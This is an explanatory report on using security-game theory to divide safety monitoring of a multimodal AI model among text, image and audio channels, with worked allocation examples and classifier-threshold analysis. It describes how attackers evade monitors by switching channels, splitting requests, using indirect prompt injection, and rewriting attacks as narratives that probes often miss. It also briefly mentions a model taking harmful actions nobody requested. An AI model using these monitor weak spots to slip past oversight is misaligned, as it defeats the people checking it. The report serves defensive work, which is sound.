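# Allocating scarce safety monitoring across input channels against an attacker who chooses the channel

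## The defender's problem and the parts of the model

Companies that offer AI models to the public monitor inputs and outputs to try to stop uses that their rules forbid, such as getting help with weapons, fraud or breaking into computer systems. A multimodal model accepts images, audio, video and files as well as text, so a user can send the same request through several channels. A channel can be a modality such as audio, a file type, or a separate stream of traffic such as the developer interface. Monitoring takes money, computing time and staff, and the operator has to decide how much to devote to each channel, knowing that an attacker may look for the least monitored one.

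An operator might run an assistant that accepts text, images and audio. It receives a million conversations a day, and twenty reviewers can each read a hundred, so together they read 2,000, or one in five hundred (the figures are invented). One user wants instructions for making a toxic agent, which the operator prohibits. The user can type the question, photograph a handwritten copy or speak it, and doesn't much care which. Most past abuse came in as text, so the operator assigns all twenty reviewers to text. The user sends a photograph instead. Some weeks later the operator notices and moves ten reviewers to images, and the user switches to speech.

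Assigning reviewers based on last month's incidents puts them where attackers used to be. Splitting them equally devotes as much review to a channel through which the model gives little useful help as to one through which it gives a lot. The operator needs an allocation that still works well after the attacker has responded to it. Security games are the branch of game theory concerned with finding such allocations.

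### What monitoring consists of today

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, covers five practices that developers rely on: filtering training data, later training, evaluation before release, monitoring, and access control. The first two change the model itself, and the last two operate once the model is in use. Monitoring is the easiest for an operator to shift from one channel to another.

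Most monitoring is automatic and happens in real time. A classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories, scans a conversation and can block the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier system that scans every conversation. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the response falls into a prohibited class. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer partway through while a separate check runs. A cascade is an arrangement like this, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more.

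A block can mean handing a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic's Fable 5 does with flagged requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. Even a low flag rate can produce too many cases to review. If filters flagged only 2% of a million daily sessions, they would produce 20,000 cases, ten times what the twenty reviewers in the example could read. Many of those cases would be harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company has since retrained its biology classifier to flag far fewer benign requests.

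Offline monitoring runs after the conversation, when no user is waiting. The reason for having it, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), is that a classifier without limits on delay and computing cost can outperform one that has to keep pace with the answer. Anthropic uses its offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a request to get past the safeguards. The report also gives a little evidence that capacity is scarce. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones it had used in its large public red-teaming exercise, and it warned that the deployed system might be less robust as a result.

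Human review comes last. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, regards human review as harder to exploit than automated methods in the near term, since people judge ambiguous cases better. It also calls human review inherently slow and difficult to scale, and notes that users lose privacy when staff read what they write. OpenAI accordingly sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and then, "in certain cases", to a person.

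After a detection, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, switch it to a more restrictive configuration, or suspend or ban it. It also reports some users to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals, so readers cannot tell from it what share of dangerous users the monitoring finds.

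The value of a check depends heavily on when it runs. A real-time block leaves the attacker with nothing, whereas offline monitoring finds the attack after the answer has gone out, when the operator can only close the account or repair the weakness. For some harms that may be enough. Anthropic expects a person without expert training working towards a chemical or biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a ban in the second week would still cut off most of the help. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

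Some monitors work on only one channel. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images, which does not help protect audio. An operator with a good image classifier and a poor audio one has allocated more protection to images than to audio, even if no one did so deliberately.

### Who the attackers are

The person with the toxin question is a misuser, someone who holds an account and wants the system to produce something forbidden. Misusers differ widely in skill and purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel, which published a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. OpenAI's investigators followed AI-generated social media posts to a website of copied and misattributed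 academic work, and banned the accounts. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Anthropic's threat model concerns a rarer and more dangerous user, who needs a jailbreak that works on nearly every question in a field. In its public exercise, 339 participants got past the classifiers on one chemical weapons question, but only four of them managed all eight, taking about fifty hours on average. A serious misuser is therefore likely to persist and to learn from failures.

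An outsider who plants content, unlike a misuser, has no conversation with the system. The outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document and waits for someone else's assistant to read them, hoping it will obey and, for example, send private data to a stranger. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. The user is its victim, so banning the user's account would punish the wrong person. The outsider often cannot see whether the attempt worked. Choosing a channel, which for the misuser means picking a way to ask, here means picking a place where the assistant will read.

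OpenAI tests against both. It reports that robustness to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query with Astra. The attacks in that test came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so an outsider with unfamiliar methods could well succeed on more than the remaining 0.21% of queries.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds a danger that involves no attacker, in which the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI watches for these with a separate monitor, which does not run on Chat Completions, an older programming interface, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. This decision resembles the one about channels, since OpenAI leaves this monitor off a route where the model can do less. But nobody is choosing the route to escape the monitor, so a game against an attacker who picks an input channel does not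 describe the problem. That game best fits the misuser, and it fits the outsider with different payoffs and penalties.

### The security game in words

In a security game, a defender with limited resources protects several targets, and an attacker chooses which one to attack. In AI monitoring, the defender is the operator and the targets are the input channels. The operator's budget is its total monitoring capacity, measured as the number of channels it could cover completely if each required the same resources. A channel's coverage is the probability that the operator inspects an attack on it. Because a lightweight classifier can scan everything, the scarce resource is usually the more intensive scrutiny that follows, and coverage is best read as the chance that an attack receives that scrutiny.

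Each channel also has a value, which is what the attacker gains from an attack there if nobody stops it. For the person with the toxin question, a channel through which the model gives full and accurate help is worth more than one through which it misreads half the words. The attacker weighs each channel's value against the risk of inspection and chooses the channel with the highest expected return. That return is the attacker's value, and in the simplest version of the game the defender divides the budget to minimize it.

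The defender first commits to a policy, and the attacker then responds to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg commitment, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s analysed markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival. The policy may be a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Randomness helps because an observer can find the gaps in a fixed timetable. Even if an operator announced that it inspects one in five image conversations, chosen at random, a user would not know whether a particular photograph was in the sample. Random selection is also easier for software than for guards, who have to walk between terminals.

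*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard payoffs. An attacker does at least as well on an unprotected target as on a protected one, and the defender does at least as well when the attacked target is protected. To keep the calculation small, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chose and whether the defender had protected it. For example, the harm from a successful image attack does not depend on how well the operator guards audio. This is reasonable for a single request, but less so for a request that someone has split into pieces.

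Researchers developed these models for counter-terrorism. Work on them has appeared regularly since 2007 at AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents, and American agencies adopted them because they had more places to guard than officers. Los Angeles International Airport, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Coast Guard all used the models to schedule patrols, and others extended them to wildlife protection, traffic enforcement and auditing. Kim and colleagues cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government, though one of them, Milind Tambe, helped build the Los Angeles system, and the figure does not measure attacks prevented.

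### A proposal for AI oversight

Kim and colleagues suggest three uses for security games in AI, one of which is auditing training data. Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model on their preferences, so a dishonest annotator can corrupt the result. In work that Kim and colleagues cite, poisoning 1–5% of the preference data meaningfully shifted a model's outputs. Under their proposal, the developer would commit in advance to a randomised plan for rechecking samples, with more checks on those that influence the model most. Kim and colleagues accept that annotators would see only part of this plan. They argue that assuming an informed attacker is cautious, since a policy that works despite partial leakage should also work in milder conditions. That argument is sound when the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, because the best policy then guarantees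 the same minimum whether or not anyone observes it. When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the argument needs more support than Kim and colleagues give it.

They would also use the game to assign evaluators. An auditing organisation has a limited number of human experts and weaker AI models to test a new system in coding, medicine, law and other domains. Coding errors may be common but do little damage, while medical errors are rarer and more harmful. The game would determine how much effort each domain receives, and the evaluators would then attack the system within their domain using the usual methods.

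The remaining use is in deployment, where a company that runs several models of differing cost and reliability has to decide which model handles which task, and an adversary will look for tasks given to a weaker model. Here, as with the evaluators, Kim and colleagues let the "attacker" stand for nature, meaning failures that nobody intends. This is mathematically valid, but it changes the advice because accidents do not move to another domain when an auditor arrives. Planning against a hostile opponent may therefore put too much effort into unlikely failures and too little into frequent ones.

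They name serious difficulties. To estimate payoffs for a data audit, a developer must work out how much damage each corrupted sample causes, using noisy data and annotators who may collude. Different kinds of evaluators make different mistakes, and no common framework describes them. Tasks combine, so it is unclear what counts as one target. In deployment, the list of tasks is open-ended, the risks shift while the operator is still learning them, and everything has to run in real time. Their six-page position paper has no experiments and ends with a call for test environments in which others could try the idea.

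None of the three uses divides monitoring among input modalities. The closest is the assignment of evaluators, which Kim and colleagues mention could continue as monitoring after release, but its targets are subject areas and its evaluators look for faults in the model. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies a Stackelberg game to jailbreaking, but it addresses how attacker and defender keep adapting to each other rather than how to allocate reviewers. A model of the channel problem therefore has to combine mathematics from patrol scheduling, error rates from work on classifiers, and attacker behaviour from red-teaming and reports of misuse, and evidence for one of these parts does not show that they work together.

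### What the model assumes

The simplest version of the game has seven assumptions. Airport security satisfies several of them fairly well, but all seven are open to doubt for an AI system.

1. The operator knows the channels. Somebody can list every route by which input reaches the model, including text inside a picture and instructions inside an attached file.

2. The operator knows the payoffs. Anthropic says of weapons misuse that nobody can yet quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics, and Kim and colleagues meet the same obstacle in all three of their proposed uses.

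3. Inspection detects. In the basic game, an attack that the defender inspects is an attack that fails. When the testing organisation SecureBio tried Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse.

4. The attacker observes the coverage before choosing. Anyone can stand in a terminal and watch the patrols. A misuser sees only refusals and bans, and OpenAI leaves details out of its public safeguards summary because they might help attackers.

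5. The attacker makes one attempt. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), tests showed sophisticated attackers getting past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

6. The attacker uses one channel at a time. OpenAI's own threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, and its image tests already use requests that mix pictures with text.

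7. The attacker has no better place to go. Someone whom the operator turns away can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it with nobody watching. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

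## Solving the allocation for three channels

In the standard security game, each target has four payoffs. Two belong to the attacker, one for an attack on a covered target and one for an attack on an uncovered target, and the defender has two for the same cases. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, use a sample target on which an uncovered attack brings the attacker 30 and costs the defender 20, while a covered one costs the attacker 10 and brings the defender 5. If the defender covers the target with probability c, each side's expected payoff is a weighted average:

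expected payoff = c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered)

For the sample target, the expected payoff from an attack is 30 − 40c for the attacker and −20 + 25c for the defender. At a coverage of c = 0.75, the attacker expects to gain nothing, but the defender still expects to lose 1.25 if the attack comes.

A simpler version needs only one number per channel. Suppose that an attack fails whenever the operator inspects it, and that the operator loses exactly what the attacker gains from a success, which makes the game zero-sum. The attacker's return on a channel with value V and coverage c is then V(1 − c). Covering a channel completely uses a fixed amount of the operator's budget B, and partial coverage uses a proportional share of that amount. The total across channels cannot exceed B. Within that limit, the operator tries to minimize w, the attacker's best return on any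 channel.

Suppose the assistant that accepts text, images and audio has channel values of 10, 8 and 4, in that order. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but only their ratios affect the split. Doubling all three doubles w without changing the best coverage. Suppose also that the channels cost the same to cover and that B = 1, so the operator can inspect everything on one channel, a third of the traffic on each, or anything in between.

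### Why the covered channels tie

Suppose the operator covers both text and images, and text gives the attacker the higher return. Moving a little coverage from images to text lowers the return on text and raises the return on images. Because the return on images started lower, the attacker's best option is now worse. The operator can keep moving coverage until the two returns are equal. An allocation in which some covered channel returns less than w therefore cannot be the best one.

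An uncovered channel returns its full value V, and V cannot exceed w, since w is by definition the highest return available. So at the optimum every covered channel returns exactly w and every uncovered channel returns w or less. Setting V(1 − c) equal to w gives the coverage of each channel:

c = 1 − w/V if V is greater than w, and c = 0 otherwise

The allocation equalizes the attacker's return across the channels, so a more valuable channel needs more coverage to bring its return down to the same level.

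A lower w requires more coverage on every covered channel, so only one value of w uses the whole budget B. With equal costs and n covered channels, w = (n − B) / Σ(1/V), where the sum is over those channels. If the operator covers text and images, w = (2 − 1)/(1/10 + 1/8) = 4.44. Coverage is then 0.556 on text and 0.444 on images. Audio needs none because its value of 4 is below w.

The formula works only for the right set of channels. If the operator included audio, it would give (3 − 1)/(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/4) = 4.21 and an impossible coverage of −0.05 for audio. Trying every set is easy with three channels, but with hundreds of file types and traffic streams the operator needs a method for finding the right one.

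### Adding channels in order of value

Kiekintveld and colleagues solve this kind of allocation problem with an algorithm called ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in GAmes using Maximal Indifference). The targets that tie for the attacker's highest return form the attack set. Extra coverage lowers that return only if it goes to every target in the set, because the attacker already avoids targets outside it and can switch between those inside it. ORIGAMI therefore starts with the most valuable target and adds the others in descending order of value, each time raising coverage just enough to keep the whole set tied.

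On the three channels it runs as follows.

1. Sort the channels: text 10, image 8, audio 4. Nothing has any coverage yet, so the attack set contains only text.

2. Bring in images. The return on text has to fall from 10 to 8, which takes a coverage of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 of the budget.

3. Try to bring in audio. The returns on text and images both have to fall to 4. Text needs a coverage of 0.6, which is 0.4 more than it has, and images need 0.5. Together that is 0.9, and only 0.8 remains, so audio stays out.

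4. Divide the remaining 0.8 between text and images so that their returns fall together. A unit of coverage takes 10 off the return on text and 8 off the return on images, so the shares have to stand in the ratio 1/10 to 1/8. Text gets 0.356 and images 0.444.

Text ends with 0.2 + 0.356 = 0.556 and images with 0.444, as before.

In *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*, An, Kiekintveld and Jiang teach the method with four flights worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a single air marshal. Covering the first flight with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.33 lowers the attacker's expected return on each to 2, the same as on the uncovered third flight. Lowering all three returns to 1, to match the fourth flight, would take coverage of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5, which requires nearly two marshals. The remaining 0.17 is instead divided among the first three flights so that their returns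 stay equal, which brings their coverage to 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08.

To apply this allocation, the system draws a random number for each text conversation and sends it for closer inspection with probability 0.556. It does the same for images with probability 0.444. The choice must not depend on anything the user can predict, such as the hour or the length of the conversation.

### What the better split is worth

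Three other ways to divide the same budget look reasonable: protecting the most valuable channel completely, covering all channels equally, or covering each channel in proportion to its value.

| Allocation, B = 1 | Coverage: text / image / audio | Return: text / image / audio | Attacker's best, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on text | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 4 | 8 |
| Uniform | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 6.67 / 5.33 / 2.67 | 6.67 |
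| Proportional to value | 0.455 / 0.364 / 0.182 | 5.45 / 5.09 / 3.27 | 5.45 |
| Optimal | 0.556 / 0.444 / 0 | 4.44 / 4.44 / 4 | 4.44 |

Putting the whole budget on text does worst, because the attacker sends a photograph instead. Proportional coverage comes closest to the optimum, but it wastes 0.182 on audio, which no attacker would choose even if it were unmonitored. With uniform coverage, the operator would need a budget of 1.67, two-thirds more than the current one, to match the optimum's 4.44.

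Leaving audio uncovered is right only up to a budget of 1.1. Audio first receives coverage when w falls to 4, audio's full value. At that point text has a coverage of 0.6 and images 0.5, which add up to 1.1. At B = 1.5 the operator covers all three channels, with text at 0.684, images at 0.605 and audio at 0.211, and w is 3.16.

Each increase in the budget lowers w by less as more channels need coverage. Up to B = 0.2, all coverage goes to text, and each extra 0.1 of budget lowers w by 1. Between 0.2 and 1.1, the operator has to cover two channels, and the same increase lowers w by 0.44. Above 1.1, it has to cover three, and the increase lowers w by only 0.21. A new channel draws coverage away from the monitored channels only if it is worth more than w; if it is worth less, the operator can leave it unmonitored without raising w.

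A budget of 1 is also generous for human review, where the allocation hardly matters until automatic screening has made coverage substantial. The twenty reviewers in the opening example read one conversation in five hundred, which makes B = 0.006 if traffic splits evenly over the three channels. The best allocation puts all of it on text, which lowers w only from 10 to 9.94. If a classifier first narrows the day's million conversations to 20,000, still split evenly and including every attack, the same reviewers read a tenth of what reaches them. B is then 0.3, and the best split (0.244 on text, 0.056 on images) lowers w to 7.56.

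Because text and images are tied at the optimum, a well-informed attacker has no reason to prefer either. The number of attempts on each in an operator's incident reports is therefore weak evidence of whether the split is right. If both sides choose simultaneously, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to use images 56% of the time and text 44%, although text is the more valuable channel. An operator who responded to the larger number of image attacks by moving coverage from text to images would make text the attacker's better choice and raise w.

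### Costs, penalties and weak detectors

Channels seldom take the same amount of budget to cover. Complete coverage of a channel requires a budget equal to its traffic multiplied by the budget used per inspection, so a channel can require more because people use it heavily or because each check is slow. Suppose images and audio require twice as much budget as text for the same coverage. The operator still needs coverage of 1 − w/V on each channel it protects, but each point of image coverage now uses two points of budget. The lowest w the operator can achieve rises to 5.71, with coverage of 0.429 on text and 0.286 on images. Images take 57% of the budget and still have less coverage than before.

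Concentrating the budget on text instead, where each unit goes further, would leave images at their full value of 8. Inspection costs determine how low the operator can push the attacker's return, but the covered channels must still give the attacker equal returns, because the attacker does not care what an inspection costs the operator.

Some attackers lose more than the attempt when the operator catches them. If detection closes an account worth 2 to its owner, the attacker's payoff in the covered case is −2 instead of 0, and the return becomes V(1 − c) − 2c. With equal costs and B = 1, w falls from 4.44 to 3.71. The best coverage becomes 0.524 on text, 0.429 on images and 0.048 on audio. Audio now gets some coverage because the other two returns have dropped below 4. Without the penalty, the operator would need 24% more capacity to reach the same w. An outsider who plants instructions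 in a web page has no account to close, so this penalty does not apply to them.

Inspection also misses some attacks. Let d be the detection rate, the share of inspected attacks that inspection catches. The attacker's return is then V(1 − dc). In the four-payoff form, an attacker who meets an inspection now gets V(1 − d) on average instead of nothing. Suppose inspection catches 90% of attacks on text and 60% on images. Lowering the attacker's return on a channel to w now takes a coverage of (1 − w/V)/d, which is more than before on both channels and much more on images. With equal costs and B = 1, w is 5.57, with coverage of 0.493 on text and 0.507 on images.

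So the channel with the worse detector gets more of the capacity than it did when detection was perfect, and slightly more than text, although text is worth more. This goes against the instinct to put reviewers where they catch the most, but the attacker will use whichever channel returns more, and a detector that misses two attacks in five has to run more often to have the same effect. The share for images keeps growing as the detector gets worse. At a detection rate of 10% on images, the best split uses 71% of the capacity there for a small gain, lowering w to 7.43 from the 8 it would be if the operator did not monitor images.

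An operator in that position would do better to improve the detector. Raising the detection rate on images from 60% to 90% lowers w from 5.57 to 4.89, and the operator would need 22% more inspection capacity to get the same result. This assumes the operator can raise the detection rate without flagging more harmless images, which is often untrue of a classifier.

More capacity also can't push the attacker's return below 3.2, because an attack on images still returns 8 × (1 − 0.6) = 3.2 when the operator inspects every image. ORIGAMI handles this case by stopping when any target reaches a coverage of 1 and setting coverage on the other targets so that the attacker's return is the same there. If inspection catches 90% of attacks on audio as well, the operator reaches 3.2 with a budget of 1.98: 0.756 on text, 1 on images and 0.222 on audio. Adding the remaining 1.02 needed to cover all three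 channels fully would not reduce w.

Kiekintveld and colleagues require coverage to make some difference on every target, while Kim and colleagues allow targets where it makes none. A channel where inspection never catches anything is a target of this kind. Its d is zero, so the division by d is undefined. The operator should spend nothing on it, because the attacker gets the full V however much the operator inspects.

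Operators usually have more than one kind of protection, and each may work better on some channels than on others. *A two-resource allocation algorithm* deals with a closely related problem, in which a defender has limited amounts of two resources whose effectiveness varies by site. Expected damage at a site falls linearly as the defender adds either resource, until the site is fully protected. Computing time for classifiers and hours of human review would fit that description if their effects added up, but they may not, because a reviewer and a classifier can easily miss the same attack.

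### When gains and losses differ

So far, the operator has lost exactly what the attacker gained. An and colleagues argue that this is rarely true of physical attacks, because the two sides weigh casualties, economic damage and symbolic value differently, and each may be indifferent to what the other spends on attack or defence. Gains and losses also differ in AI misuse. A fraudster may earn a few hundred dollars from a forged document that does the operator much more harm through lost trust.

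In this example, the attacker's values remain 10, 8 and 4, with perfect detection, equal costs and B = 1, but the operator loses 6 from a successful attack on text, 20 on images and 1 on audio. The best coverage does not change, even though the operator now loses the most on images. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that ORIGAMI, which uses only the attacker's payoffs, finds an optimal allocation for the defender, provided that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

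The operator cannot improve on coverage of 0.556 and 0.444 because the attacker can switch channels. To do better, the operator would have to raise coverage on the channel that the attacker ends up using. The budget is already spent, so the extra coverage must come from the other channel in the attack set. That other channel then gives the attacker a higher return, so the attacker switches to it and faces less coverage than before.

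The operator's loss, however, now depends on how the attacker breaks the tie. The operator loses an average of 6 × 0.444 = 2.67 if the attack is on text and 20 × 0.556 = 11.1 if it is on images. The usual solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the option that is better for the defender. The defender can normally bring this about with a small shift in coverage. If the operator moves 0.01 of coverage from text to images, text returns 4.54 to the attacker and images return 4.36, so the attacker strictly prefers text, and the operator expects to lose 2.73. But the preference is slight. If images were really worth 8.5 to the attacker, they would return 4.64, the attacker would choose them, and the operator would expect to lose 10.9. In the zero-sum game, a wrong guess about the attacker's choice can't raise the operator's expected loss above w, because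 w is the most the operator expects to lose on any channel.

Steering the attacker to a less harmful channel can reduce the operator's loss much more than spreading losses evenly. Once the budget passes 1.1, the operator can hold the attacker's return from text and images just below 4, leaving audio as the attacker's best choice. The attacker's return falls only slightly, from 4.44 to 4, but the operator's loss drops from 2.67 to 1. With uniform coverage and the same budget, the attacker would choose text and the operator would lose 3.80, so steering cuts the loss by 74%.

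*Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reports a reduction in expected loss of about that size in a numerical example. The paper presents software for problems in which one decision-maker has to anticipate another's best response, and one of its demonstrations is a security game. Each target has its own attacker reward, defender loss and measure of how much coverage reduces the attacker's payoff. The defender minimises expected loss plus a small penalty on squared coverage, which discourages concentrating protection on a few targets. The optimised allocation cut expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage and by about 90% compared with no coverage. Zhu and Boedecker generated the numbers at random to show that the software works, so the 80% applies to one random instance and doesn't predict how much an AI operator would gain. In the zero-sum version of the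 three-channel example, the corresponding reduction is 33%. An operator's gain depends heavily on whether the channels the attacker prefers are also the ones that harm the operator most.

When interests differ, moving first can itself be an advantage. An and Tambe illustrate this in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* with a small non-security game in which the leader chooses between actions a and b, and the follower between c and d.

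| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3 to leader, 1 to follower | 5 to leader, 0 to follower |
| Leader plays b | 2 to leader, 0 to follower | 4 to leader, 2 to follower |

If both players choose at once, the leader never plays b, because a is better whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to a is c, so the leader gets 3. If the leader can commit to b in advance, the follower does best with d and the leader gets 4. Committing to toss a fair coin between a and b is even better for the leader, because the follower still prefers d and the leader averages 4.5.

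Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, cite a proof by Yin and colleagues that, in the security games discussed here, the defender's optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker cannot observe it. An operator can therefore use the same allocation even if it does not know whether attackers can see its coverage, as long as it has the payoffs right.

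### When the calculation becomes hard

The oldest way to solve such a game is to list every possible deployment of the defender's resources and find the best probability of using each one. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that this takes one optimisation problem for each target the attacker could choose. For each target, the defender finds the best policy under which the attacker would choose it, then keeps the best of these policies. The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the list.

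The list can be enormous. Ten air marshals can cover a hundred flights in 1.7 × 10¹³ ways. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided listing them by using one coverage probability per target. On random games with five resources, an earlier solver that used the full list ran out of memory at around 20 targets. With 25 resources and 3,000 targets, their solver for more general payoffs took 13 minutes, while ORIGAMI took seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 resources, ORIGAMI finished in an hour and a half on a machine with two gigabytes of memory.

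Later work solved the easy cases even faster. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, gave an algorithm for identical resources that always stop an attack. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of targets, n. *Additive Security Games* (2022) describes an algorithm for resources that do not always stop an attack, such as the image detector that catches 60%. Its running time grows in proportion to n log n.

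Coverage probabilities are useful only if the defender can turn them into actual assignments. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that this is always possible when each resource covers one target at a time, even if some resources can only cover certain targets. It may not be possible when one resource covers a set of targets together, which they call a schedule. For example, an air marshal who flies out to Europe also has to fly back.

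One of their examples has four targets and two resources. Each resource can cover either of two pairs of targets, and whichever pairs the two resources cover, the pairs share one target. If each resource spends half its time on each of its pairs, adding the probabilities gives every target a coverage of 1. But the two resources can cover at most three targets at once, so one is always uncovered, and no schedule can achieve that total even though the probabilities for each pair are correct.

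Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the defender can find the best policy in polynomial time when resources are identical and each schedule covers at most two targets. With schedules of three or more targets, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If the resources are of different types, the problem is NP-hard even with two targets per schedule. Both problems remain NP-hard when the game is zero-sum.

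*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) traces the difficulty of finding the strong Stackelberg equilibrium to a simpler task, picking the best single deployment when the defender already knows how much protecting each target is worth. A fast method exists for one if and only if a fast method exists for the other. When channels are separate and take the same resources to monitor, the simpler task is trivial because the defender picks the channels with the highest worth. With bundles, the defender has to find the combination of schedules that covers the most worth without too much overlap, which can itself be hard.

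A reviewer who opens a session usually sees its text, images and audio together, which bundles the three channels into one schedule. Reviewers also differ in languages and training, which makes them resources of different types. Under the theorems, these features formally place the operator's problem among the NP-hard cases, but NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as the problem gets large. Twenty interchangeable reviewers can be divided among three channels in only 231 ways, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Even for air marshals, Kiekintveld and colleagues found that simple approximate methods came close to the optimal coverage on realistic data.

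Having several types of attacker also makes the calculation harder. If one group values images most and another values audio, the operator has to choose a single coverage against both, weighing each by how common it is. An and colleagues credit Conitzer and Sandholm with proving that this is also NP-hard in general. Solvers have still become good at it. One that An and colleagues describe handled fifty types of attacker in 55 minutes, and an operator that separates misusers from outsiders who plant instructions has only two types.

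## Setting a classifier's threshold on each channel

Unlike a patrol, which can be at only one terminal at a time, a classifier can cover every channel at once, but it has other limits. Large monitors use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra notes that monitoring all of the model's tool use for misaligned actions has a "significant compute cost". Labelled examples are scarce for newer modalities. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier trained on 45.2 million open-source text samples but only 4.5 million samples with images. Users also tolerate only so many wrongful blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its practical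 use.

### Detection against false positives

A classifier gives each input a score, and the system acts on inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other across all thresholds. Choosing a threshold picks a point on the curve, whereas better training data or a larger model can raise the whole curve.

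The same threshold can produce very different results with two classifiers. Calvi and colleagues trained one version of Shieldstral on public data and another with generated examples added. On the same validation set, the first caught 46% of the violations, and 91% of the inputs it flagged were real violations. The second caught 95% of the violations, but only 76% of the inputs it flagged were real ones. An operator therefore has to measure how both rates change with the threshold on each channel before choosing one.

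Choosing a threshold requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this explicitly in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because attacks are very rare, they gave a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. A false positive on a harmless security question got less weight than either. They then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error.

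Selecting a classifier by a weighted average of its error rates works well if the mix of attacks stays fixed. The selected classifier missed 9% of short attacks and 3% of attacks placed in very long prompts, but 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives. The average hides the 42% miss rate, which is the one an attacker would look for.

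### Thresholds when the attacker picks the target

Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, modelled the choice of thresholds as a Stackelberg game. Spear phishing means sending a malicious email to a carefully chosen person. An organisation uses one email classifier, with a known trade-off between false positives and false negatives, and sets a separate threshold for each user. The attacker then picks up to A users to target, because sending the same malicious email to everyone would raise an alarm.

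For each user, f is the probability that the filter misses a malicious email, and FP(f) is the false-positive rate that goes with it. L is the expected damage from delivering targeted attacks to that user, N is the damage from untargeted malicious email, and C is the cost of losing legitimate email. The payoffs are:

attacker's payoff = sum of f × L over the targeted users

defender's loss = attacker's payoff + sum of [f × N + FP(f) × C] over all users

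The attacker targets the A users with the highest f × L. This product plays the same role as V(1 − c) in the patrol game.

Each user has a strict threshold that would be best if the attacker were certain to target them, and a laxer one for when the attacker is certain not to. Laszka and colleagues proved that the optimal policy adjusts these thresholds to move users' f × L towards a common level, Λ. If the lax threshold would leave an untargeted user's f × L above Λ, the defender tightens it until the product equals Λ. If the strict threshold would push a targeted user's product below Λ, the defender loosens it until the product equals Λ. Tightening it further would only send the attacker to someone else and lose the organisation more legitimate email.

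To find the best Λ, the defender tries many values. For each one, it calculates every user's loss when targeted and when not, and treats the A users with the smallest difference as the targets. The search is short because the test set limits the number of points on a classifier's measured curve.

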